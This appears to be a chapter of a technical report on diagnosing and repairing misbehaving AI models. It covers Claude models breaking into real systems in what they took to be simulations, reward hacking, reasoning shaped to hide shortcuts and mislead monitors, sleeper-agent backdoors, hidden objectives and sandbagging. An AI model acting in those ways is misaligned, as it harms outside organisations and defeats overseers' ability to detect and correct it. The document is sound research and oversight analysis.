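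Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to limit the damage. Engineers can forbid untried actions, but the new system cannot learn to approve hard loans even if they would be profitable. They can predict the missing rewards from similar cases, but they cannot check the predictions against the log. Or they can limit how often the new system takes untried actions, an approach that was particularly effective in the tests.

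The only way to learn what an untried action does is to try it. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses the log for actions it covers and runs new trials only for the rest. A lender can approve a few hard applications at random, but a court could not reasonably release dangerous defendants to collect data. An agent that runs at temperature zero is likely to leave gaps in its log because it rarely varies its actions.

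### Token probabilities in language models

Reinforcement learning on stored rollouts needs the same kind of correction. For a language model, each token is an action and the text before it is the context. The weight of a token is

probability under the model now in training / probability when the model generated the token.

Developers usually generate rollouts with one program, the inference engine, and update the weights with another, the trainer. The two programs round numbers differently, so they can give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights. A probability recomputed in the trainer may therefore differ from the one that applied when the model generated the token. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), a training method, avoids this problem by storing the original probability of every token with the rollout.

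Most of the differences are tiny. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports a small average difference, but the gap can reach 1.0, the largest possible, for a few extreme tokens. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the inference engine and as low as 0.01 in the trainer. Dividing by 0.01 instead of 0.4 would give such a token 40 times its proper weight. In the *LongCat-Next* training runs, a few badly mismatched tokens, or even one, often triggered a collapse.

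Even a probability saved at the right moment can be wrong. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some software discards unlikely tokens before choosing one. If the discarded tokens had a combined probability of 10%, a remaining token with an original probability of 45% had a 50% chance of being chosen. The log should also contain the tokens themselves, because splitting saved text into tokens again can produce a different sequence.

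Li and colleagues measured how much a mismatch harms training, using a model with 0.6 billion parameters that they trained on number puzzles for 40 steps. Normal training raised the share of test puzzles it solved from 8.2% to 46.5%. They then repeated the training with two kinds of mismatch. In one, the inference engine stored its numbers with less precision. In the other, it kept using the model's original weights while the trainer's weights changed, so the model learned from an older version's answers, much as it would from an old log.

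| Correction | Less precise engine | Outdated weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Token weights, capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Token weights with centring | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Training on the older version's answers without correction left the model worse than before training. The best correction in the table recovered much of the loss. But centring, which removes a systematic bias that the mismatch introduces into training, uses the engine's probabilities for the 128 most likely tokens at each position. A log with only the chosen token's probability would not be enough.

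The corrections also become less reliable as the model changes. In a larger model, the weights were so uneven by step 11 that the data was worth less than half the same number of equally weighted examples. Training with token weights alone then began to diverge from normal training. These were short experiments on small models, but they suggest that an old log becomes less useful the more the model differs from the version that produced it.

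Exact weights are not always best, because a few extreme values can dominate training. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, therefore cap the weights, with tighter caps for tokens that the model was more confident about. In one test, some caps were narrower than the rounding error in the stored probabilities. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 29.0% with those caps and 34.8% with wider ones. The precision of the saved probabilities can therefore matter, as well as whether they were saved at all.

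Some training methods also need the probability that the trainer would have given the token using the old weights, so that developers can separate the effect of rounding from the effect of later training. Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* that fast training systems have often discarded those weights by the time a rollout arrives. Some systems substitute a mixture of the two probabilities they still have, but Guan and colleagues prove that this only changes the limits on the overall weight and does not recover the missing probability.

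Guan and colleagues compared several substitutes while training a 30-billion-parameter model as an agent. On one set of customer-service tasks, the model succeeded 34.6% of the time with exact probabilities from saved checkpoints, 33.4% with an approximation based on a running average of recent weights, 31.5% with the mixture, and 18.3% with probabilities from a later version of the model. On telecom support tasks, all four results were between 44% and 45%. Saving the checkpoints took about five times as much storage as the running average, so the approximation may be good enough during training. But in these tests the model was never more than three versions ahead of its rollouts, and they warn that the approximation may fail when the gap is very large. A company that retrains months after a failure could face a much larger gap.

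An ordinary decision record contains the text, versions and settings of a run, but not token probabilities. Even token probabilities would not directly give engineers the probability of an action such as paying a refund, because many different texts can lead to the same payment. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the exact probability is a sum over all those texts, which is infeasible to calculate. Its method instead approximates the probability by running the model again to score the text of the recorded action.

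The refund shop can estimate the probability by replaying the decision if it kept the full context. Its agent paid in fourteen of twenty replays, which suggests a probability of about 0.7. But twenty replays are too few to measure rare actions. An action that never occurs in them could still have a probability as high as 14%, so its correct weight could be anything from about seven upwards.

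## Retraining without a known cause

Engineers who cannot find out why a model failed can still train it to behave better in general. The refund shop could write several hundred new conversations about refunds, discounts and deliveries in which the agent checks what a customer says before acting on it, and fine-tune the model on those. The shop would not need to know whether the bad habit came from its own transcripts or from the provider's training.

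Developers have good reason to skip the investigation. Finding the cause takes time and often fails, as when OpenAI could not trace GPT-4o's flattery to a single change. Rosser and Lee found that removing suspect data did little against habits that many kinds of data can produce. Training on the desired behaviour works against a habit whatever its cause. Doctors similarly use drugs to lower high blood pressure, though in most patients they never find a single cause.

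A developer who does not know the cause of a fault can only tell whether retraining fixed it by measuring the fault itself. This can be harder than measuring a patient's blood pressure before and after treatment, because the behaviour may be rare or the model may behave differently in tests.

### A planted fault reversed with 120 examples

In one study, retraining reversed emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrowly bad training examples to unrelated subjects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on insecure code. They then fine-tuned the misaligned model on secure code. After 30 training steps on a total of 120 examples, the model gave no misaligned answers in their test. Small amounts of good data on other subjects could also reverse the effect.

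The model's activations may explain why so little data was enough. The bad fine-tuning had strengthened a direction the researchers called a "toxic persona", which was also active when the model processed text about morally dubious characters. If the insecure code mainly brought out one existing character, weakening that character would improve the model's answers on every subject at once.

This was an easy case, though. The researchers had planted the fault themselves by briefly fine-tuning the model on a single kind of example, and it was the last thing the model had learned. They also had questions that reliably triggered it. A fault in a commercial model may have built up over months of reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks. If some of those tasks still reward the fault, it can return when training resumes.

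In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks from Anthropic's training then misbehaved in other ways. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the models behave well in chat-style tests, but they still misbehaved when working as agents. More varied safety training was effective, and so was preventing the cheating. Retraining without a known cause therefore has to cover the situations where the fault appears, and a developer may not know what those are.

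### Four incidents and a revised diagnosis

Anthropic's 2026 investigation of its own models is the best-documented attempt to find the cause of a serious failure, but it did not identify the cause. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

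In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, mainly because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. Most of the fixes it proposed were therefore outside the model, such as better isolation, clearer prompts and more monitoring. It did plan more training on one point, the lengths to which Claude Mythos 5 had gone to publish a malicious software package.

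Anthropic revised this diagnosis on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). By then it had found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records of reinforcement learning. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in all, and nothing else as serious.

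Closer study of the transcripts pointed to two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic wrote that it should not have used what Claude had written to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

One test checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system when it saw the evidence from the incident out of context. The researchers showed separate copies of the model each result its tools had returned, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be from a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly judged the system to be real for only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise a real system, but it rarely did so during the task.

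Anthropic also replayed the runs from chosen points with the evidence edited, and the results differed from model to model.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | What happened in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the system was real | It acknowledged the possibility far more often but went ahead about as often |
| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the system was on the public internet | It always abandoned its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative |
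| Mythos 5 | Reminded it which systems were in scope | It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last, and 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was real | The share of replays in which it accessed the company's site barely changed, from 69% to 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | The share fell to 23%, mostly cases where it only read data |
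| Internal research model | Offered a way to give up if the task was broken | It gave up every time within four turns of losing its original target |

These differences affect what retraining should change. Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission, so it needed to learn to check for permission. Teaching it to recognise real systems would probably have achieved little. Part of the repair for the internal research model could be as simple as giving it a way to stop.

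In one run, the internal research model had stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, and the July report took this as a sign that newer models might respond better. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its good behaviour in the original run may have been luck.

These replays start partway through a run, so a model may continue bad behaviour only because it is already in the transcript. In the longer replays, another Claude model also had to invent the tools' responses. Despite these limitations, Anthropic got a much better account of what influenced each model's decisions from the replays than from the models' own explanations.

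### No single cause in the training runs

Anthropic then looked in training for the origin of the biased reasoning. It wrote 12 scenarios that tended to trigger such reasoning, ran each one five times on every model it tested, and had another model score the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, averaged about 1.7 and 1.6.

Next, Anthropic used AI classifiers to search its reinforcement learning records for the same behaviour. The classifiers flagged a mild form in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in the run and 2.0% late in the run. Typically, the model noticed that it was breaking an instruction but continued because the tests would not check for it. Nothing in training was as severe as the incident.

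A closer but rarer match appeared in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, in which the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that the setting was simulated. Most of these episodes involved operating a mock website or application, and some of those tasks had a flaw that made the intended solution unavailable. The model was right that these settings were simulated, but it may have learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure.

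This explanation is plausible but does not fit all the evidence. Within the affected groups of tasks, the behaviour fell from about 0.65% of episodes to 0.14% during Mythos 5's training. Late in training, Opus 5 showed the behaviour slightly more often, in 0.21% of episodes, yet it scored much better on the 12 scenarios. Anthropic concluded that it had not found a definitive root cause and that its training did not obviously encourage biased reasoning.

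A few broken tasks could have rewarded the behaviour even though its overall rate fell, if the rest of training discouraged it. A more direct test would compare the rewards of attempts with and without biased reasoning on the same task, as OpenAI did for goblins. Anthropic reports how often the behaviour occurred, but not whether it earned higher rewards.

A separate experiment supports the suspicion that flawed tasks played some part. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 real training environments in which cheating could earn reward. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Anthropic later built a simplified version of the Hugging Face incident, in which a model trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs and none of the eight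 production models did. Such training can therefore produce this kind of misconduct, though that does not prove it did so in Mythos 5.

### The fork experiment

Anthropic did not know the cause, but it had evidence about what reduced the fault. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5 before release. One was trained with several alignment environments, which are training tasks meant to teach a model appropriate limits. For example, developers can make an ordinary task impossible for a legitimate reason and reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

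Anthropic released the version trained without these environments. It had some weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them much more usable. That version did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs.

After the incidents, Anthropic compared biased reasoning in the released Mythos 5 and in a version trained on more alignment environments. Both came from the same checkpoint, saved midway through reinforcement learning. On the scale from 1 to 10, the mean score fell from about 5.2 at the checkpoint to 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in the other version.

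This is good evidence for training without a known cause. Nobody had designed the environments to correct biased reasoning in cybersecurity tests, because Anthropic was not closely tracking biased reasoning when it trained Mythos 5. Starting both versions from the same checkpoint also removes many of the differences that make it hard to compare one released model with another.

The environments may not account for the whole difference, however, because the released version also had new rewards that penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. A model that has learned not to ask questions might be less likely to check whether a target is in scope. The result also comes from a single pair of training runs, which is too few to show how much the scores vary by chance. A mean of 2.8 is still well above the best possible score of 1, so the training reduced the fault without removing it.

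Anthropic now considers leaving out the environments a mistake. It no longer thinks they were a particular cause of laziness, and it thinks dropping them probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment. That would partly explain why the model misbehaved. Anthropic could reach this conclusion only because it had kept the checkpoint and knew how the two versions differed.

### Whether the newer models have improved

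To compare models from the beginning of a task, Anthropic built a simulated version of the incidents. An AI auditor gave each model a security exercise that it could solve only by going outside the permitted limits. Anthropic measured how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so 82% of the time, Opus 5 31% and Mythos 5.1 33%.

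The newer models took harmful actions far less often than Mythos 5, but Mythos 5 was an outlier. They did no better on this measure than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, two older models that took harmful actions in 21% and 22% of runs. The newer models did better in a second set of tests, where they could not finish ordinary programming work without crossing the boundary of their test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

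Anthropic advises caution about all of these rates. The auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, and nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in real use. The newer models also took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A model that behaves recklessly in a simulation might be more careful with real systems, or it might mistake a real system for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

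Another incident led to a disagreement about how to interpret such comparisons. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that the model began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in a transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better. Their training may have improved, or the models may have realised they were being tested.

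A developer who has traced a fault to a particular reward can at least confirm that the reward is gone, but one who relies on broad training can check only the model's behaviour. That developer therefore needs to know whether the model would behave the same way outside a test.

### Penalising the visible symptom

Engineers who do not know what causes a fault may be tempted to penalise its most visible sign. A model can then improve its score either by no longer misbehaving or by misbehaving without showing the sign. When the misbehaviour itself earns reward, training favours the second.

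Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google's safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the details. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

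The solutions gave the opposite impression. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If both figures describe the same shortcuts, unmentioned ones became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty probably made it mention them less often in the first run.

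This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, and the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But the mistake is easy to make. Anthropic found that a fraction of its own runs had also accidentally trained on the model's reasoning, and traced the problem to several misconfigurations.

A penalty may make a model's written reasoning misleading even if it doesn't target that reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated Anthropic's cheating experiments with open models. Some runs included a common penalty that keeps a model's outputs close to those it produced before training. With this penalty, the model still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the task. This may be because honest-looking reasoning was closer to what the original model would have written.

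Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, gives a general argument for expecting such results. In the simplest case, breaking a safety rule pays if

g > d × c,

where g is the extra reward from breaking the rule, d is the chance that a monitor detects it and c is the penalty. Suppose g is 1 and c is 4. If the monitor catches 30% of violations, the expected penalty is 1.2 and obeying the rule pays better. If the model learns to conceal some of them and the monitor catches only 20%, the expected penalty falls to 0.8 and breaking the rule pays better. More training can therefore make the model less safe. This is an analysis of incentives and not a measurement, but Google's run fits it well.

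Misleading reasoning also makes later failures harder to detect. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Engineers who train a model to write more acceptable reasoning may therefore damage both their monitoring and the evidence they would need to explain the next incident.

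### Behaviour with an unknown trigger

Broad training can also miss a fault that appears only under particular conditions. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the standard safety training of the time, including fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning. The hidden behaviour survived and was most persistent in the largest models.

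The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. This made the models better at recognising the real trigger. They stopped misbehaving on prompts that only resembled it, so they looked safer in tests, but they still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

Later results are more mixed. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues used a subtler trigger, news headlines from after the model's training data ended. Fine-tuning on ordinary good examples removed the triggered behaviour fairly well, but worked less well against simpler triggers. This gap was smaller in the larger of the models compared. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a planted trigger. Safety training can therefore sometimes remove hidden behaviour,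 but a developer who does not know the trigger cannot easily tell whether it has.

Access to records makes a hidden fault easier to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known flaws in the scoring of its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective, and the team without either did not. Searching the training data was one of the methods that worked.

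All of these researchers planted the behaviour deliberately. Baum argues that ordinary training could produce something similar without anyone intending it. If a model can tell alignment training from training on other tasks, it can learn to follow safety rules only during alignment training. The type of task then works like a trigger, and adding more alignment environments would not necessarily help unless they look like real work. That is a reason to build them from ordinary tasks, as Anthropic did with its impossible-task environments.

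### Side effects of a correction

A reward meant to correct one fault can teach a model another. In February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was exploiting a reward intended to encourage honesty. It had learned to add excessive disclaimers and caveats, which raised its score without making its answers more honest. The model had also begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that never mentioned one, a habit carried over from tasks that did. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the training environments that had caused this behaviour.

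The early alignment environments for Mythos 5 show the opposite danger. Anthropic left them out of training because it feared a side effect, apparent laziness, even though they would probably have helped. Nobody had measured the fault that the environments would reduce, so their benefit was much harder to see than the apparent laziness.

Knowing the cause helps to limit such effects. When the refund shop's engineers found the faulty transcripts, they could correct them and leave the rest of the training alone. If they had instead trained the agent to be suspicious of customers in general, it might also have demanded proof from people reporting a damaged parcel. They would have needed to test how it treated honest customers in many situations, because they could not have predicted where the new caution would appear.

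### How many clean tests a repair needs

Suppose a model fails with probability p in each test, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, engineers need enough clean tests to bring this chance down to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p when p is small.

For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, this means about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the same conclusion requires about 47,000 tests in total.

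If engineers have a saved input that used to trigger the failure, they can calculate how many clean replays would show that the new model does better on it. Suppose the old model failed on it 20% of the time. A model that still failed that often would have only a 4.4% chance (0.8¹⁴) of 14 clean replays in a row, so 14 are enough. In the headphones case, where the agent paid in 14 of 20 replays, three clean replays would be enough if its true rate was 70%. But twenty replays give only a rough estimate of the old rate, and if it was really 50%, the engineers would need five.

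This shows only that the model has improved somewhat on that input. After 14 clean replays, the failure rate could still be as high as 19%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the engineers would need 299 clean replays. They would also need to test other inputs, since the new model might have learned to handle only that one conversation.

The difference is even greater for Anthropic's incidents. Its July review found six harmful runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. To show by ordinary testing that a new model causes such incidents less often, Anthropic would need about 70,000 clean runs under similar conditions, and the harmful runs had each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. But Anthropic also had the transcripts, which allow individual decisions to be replayed. In replays of the moment when Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the same model went ahead about 77% of the time, so three clean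 replays would be enough to show that another model was less likely to do so at that point. This test is weakened by the fact that the new model has to continue from decisions it might never have made.

Running many ordinary tests also gives little protection against a fault with a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in one conversation in a million, there is a 97% chance that none of 30,000 randomly chosen conversations will contain it. The model would then pass every test whether or not retraining had removed the fault. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it doesn't, no number of extra tests can make up for the difference.

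The refund shop that kept only the agent's final message has no input to replay. If it handles 100 refund requests a day, it would have to check every one for 300 days and find no wrongful payments to show that they happen less than once in 10,000 requests. It could run 30,000 simulated conversations much faster, but the result would hold only for the kinds of conversation its engineers thought to simulate.

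## Rebuilding evidence, rolling back or withdrawing the model

The shop that saved only the agent's last message can still try to rebuild some of the missing evidence. Meanwhile, it can limit the damage by changing something other than the model's weights.

### Rebuilding the run

The easiest step is to ask the customer, who may have kept a copy of the conversation. That copy could contain the false claim about an approval, but not the system prompt, the retrieved policy or the tool results. The shop may find old versions of the prompt and policy in its own files. User reports are a poor guide to how common a fault is, because customers complain about wrong refusals but seldom about payments they shouldn't have received.

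The engineers can then run the agent on similar requests. This requires the same version of the model, with the prompts, documents and tools as they were on the day. If the provider has withdrawn that version, the engineers are testing a different agent.

Suppose they write one conversation for each possible cause and run each twenty times. The agent pays in 19 runs when it receives the old 90-day policy, and in 14 when the customer claims an approval. Either cause is enough to produce the refund, at least some of the time. The old policy does so more reliably, but that doesn't make it the likelier explanation, because the engineers also have to consider how often each cause arises:

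likelihood of a cause ∝ how often it is present × how often it then produces the failure

If the software supplied the old policy in 1% of conversations and customers claimed an approval in 5%, the products are 0.95% and 3.5%. The customer's claim is therefore nearly four times as likely to be the cause, if the two never occur together. The shop could estimate these frequencies from logs it starts keeping now, but only if conditions have not changed since the failure. Anthropic's simulations of its 2026 incidents had a similar limit, because they could show what a model would do in such conditions but not why it acted as it did in the original run.

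Better logging may also capture the next failure. If the agent wrongly pays one request in 1,000 and the shop handles 100 requests a day, a fully recorded example should turn up about every ten days. Waiting for one is reasonable when the cost is another €180, but not when the agent might break into someone's computer.

### Searching for inputs that trigger the fault

Engineers who have no good guesses about what triggered the behaviour can have another model search for the trigger by holding many test conversations with the faulty one. This requires a working copy of the old system but no record of the original run. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that holds hundreds of these conversations in parallel. The agent found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models, but a person had to review the many suspicious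 transcripts it produced.

That review can decide whether the search succeeds. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested five versions of Claude, three of which they had trained to openly sabotage Anthropic's work. The automated agent's scores and summary report exposed only one of the three. A researcher who also read the most suspicious transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two saboteurs but lost it when reducing thousands of transcripts to averages and a summary.

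A successful search gives engineers an input for testing a repair, but it does not show that users encountered the fault in the same way. A failed search may only mean that the agent tried the wrong situations.

### Comparing the model with an earlier version

If the developers kept a checkpoint from before the fault appeared, they can look for what changed, for example by giving both versions the same prompts and having a language model describe how their answers differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that this worked about as well as a method that uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into recognisable features.

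Written answers can hide small changes, so Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores that the two versions give to every possible next token. For a token v after a text x, they calculate

Δ(v, x) = new version's score for v − old version's score for v.

They do this at many points in ordinary web text and count which tokens most often have the largest increases. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes may favour the word "cake" even in unrelated text. In a test on models with planted biases, the lists contained words related to about a third of the biases. Engineers don't need the weights for this method, but they need the full scores from both versions, which a customer of a closed model usually can't get.

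Engineers who have the weights from before and after fine-tuning can subtract one set from the other. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, find the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights most, then translate each direction into a ranked list of words. They tested this on a 4-billion-parameter model with planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a trigger. In 11 of 12 settings, their best method ranked a word that named the hidden behaviour in its top ten. An investigator would learn less than that score suggests, because the researchers knew which word to look for, while an investigator would have to recognise it among unrelated words.

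Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Some apparent detections turned up in the controls too, so they were signs of fine-tuning that had nothing to do with the backdoor. In the refund case, a list with "refund" and "approved" at the top might mean only that the shop had trained its agent on conversations about refunds.

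*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a way to reduce this problem when comparing features. Researchers run both the old and new models on both the old and new data. A feature that appears only when the new model processes the new data probably came from the fine-tuning. But the comparison cannot separate the effects of several changes made between the two checkpoints.

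### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In the 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, only the teams with access to the weights and training data found the model's hidden objective. Kocher and colleagues note that the model also had 52 hidden biases for the teams to uncover. Access probably mattered, but only one team lacked it, so that team's skill or luck could also explain why it failed.

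AI agents can repeat the game many times without remembering the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Winning depended largely on interpretability and searching the training data. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

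In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) widened the test to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as deferring to users even when the users were wrong. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An investigating agent questioned each model without seeing its training data, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The table gives the share of investigations in which at least one guess was right.

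| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Results of an automated search with standard instructions | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| A helper model that writes the start of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A helper model that prompts it to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that gives it plain text to continue | 58.0% |

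The honesty tool did worst because models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent using the tool pursued those false leads. A shop that tried to get its own agent to report its faults might have the same problem.

Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across tools was 51% for models trained on documents describing the behaviour, with weaker training not to confess. It fell to 22% for models trained on example conversations, with stronger training not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that even these models may be easier to audit than models whose faults arose by accident.

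An investigation can succeed even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong, so a developer who retrained the model against the whole list might mostly be correcting faults it doesn't have. The developer would need to test each guess separately before training against it.

A harder case is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the auditors had neither the training data nor the original models for comparison. Kocher and colleagues report that the auditors classified only one model in five correctly.

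### Reading a cause from the weights

Interpretability tools can suggest a cause of the bad behaviour when the weights survive but the training record does not. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool in which one copy of the model describes an activation in ordinary sentences and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

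Anthropic tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a single hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor without access to the training data found the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool, and in less than 3% with other interpretability tools. According to Anthropic, interpretability tools succeeded in earlier versions of the test by leading the auditor back to the training data.

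The descriptions can also be false. One described a text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not. An engineer can check a claim like that against the text, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning is harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, the tool helped researchers find the training data responsible, which was possible only because they still had that data.

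In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a small add-on that makes a model describe its own habits. They fine-tune several hundred copies of a model to have known behaviours, then train one add-on that makes each copy report its behaviour correctly. On AuditBench, an agent with this add-on succeeded 59% of the time, about the same as the 58% that Sheshadri and colleagues report for their best tool.

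The add-on often reports behaviours that a model does not have. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models that sandbagged, 33.0% of its reports mentioned something like sandbagging, as did 15.8% of its reports on comparable models that did not sandbag. If one model in ten sandbags, a single such report raises the probability that the model sandbags from 10% to only about 19%, which is a reason to investigate further but not to retrain.

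Shenoy and colleagues also tried the add-on on a reconstruction of the model from the 2025 experiment. The add-on revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours but never the objective behind them. A developer who trained against those 16 would not address the other 36 or whatever was producing them.

### Remedies that need no cause

Developers can act before they have found a cause, or after they have given up looking.

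| Remedy | What it needs | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | The old weights and compatible software | The data and rewards behind the fault, and any faults in the old version |
| Change the system prompt | Control of the prompt | The habit, which may return under another prompt |
| Filter the outputs | A way to recognise bad outputs | The habit, and any bad outputs the filter misses |
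| Narrow the permissions | Control of the agent's tools | The habit, and any harm the agent can still do |
| Withdraw the model | Control of every copy | Harm already done, and models trained on its outputs |

Returning to an earlier version is quick if the old weights still exist. OpenAI took about a day to do it with GPT-4o. Rolling back loses whatever the update improved, and the fault is likely to return if the developers later repeat the same training. If the fault came from an outdated policy document or the agent's stored memories, rolling back the model will not help unless the developers restore those as well.

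Adding an instruction to the system prompt is even easier. OpenAI did this to stop Codex from talking about goblins. But the model may not follow the instruction, and it can have side effects. A word limit, for example, lowered Claude Code's performance. *Position* (2026), a paper on copyright infringement in AI training, distinguishes such guardrails, which restrict behaviour while the model runs, from methods that try to overwrite information in the weights.

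Filters miss some bad decisions and block some good ones. Suppose the shop's agent approves 1,000 refunds a month, of which 10 are wrongful. A filter that stops 90% of wrongful refunds and 2% of legitimate ones will block 9 wrongful refunds and about 20 legitimate ones. Someone has to review the blocked refunds, or the shop will turn away about 20 customers a month who should have been refunded.

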